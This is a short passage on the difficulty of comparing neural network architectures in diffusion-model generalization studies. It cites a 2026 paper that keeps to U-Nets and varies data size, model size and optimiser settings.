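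Comparisons between architectures are hard to control, because changing the architecture also changes the number of parameters and how easily the network trains. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) calls them "delicate", so it uses only U-Nets and varies the number of images, model size and optimiser settings.
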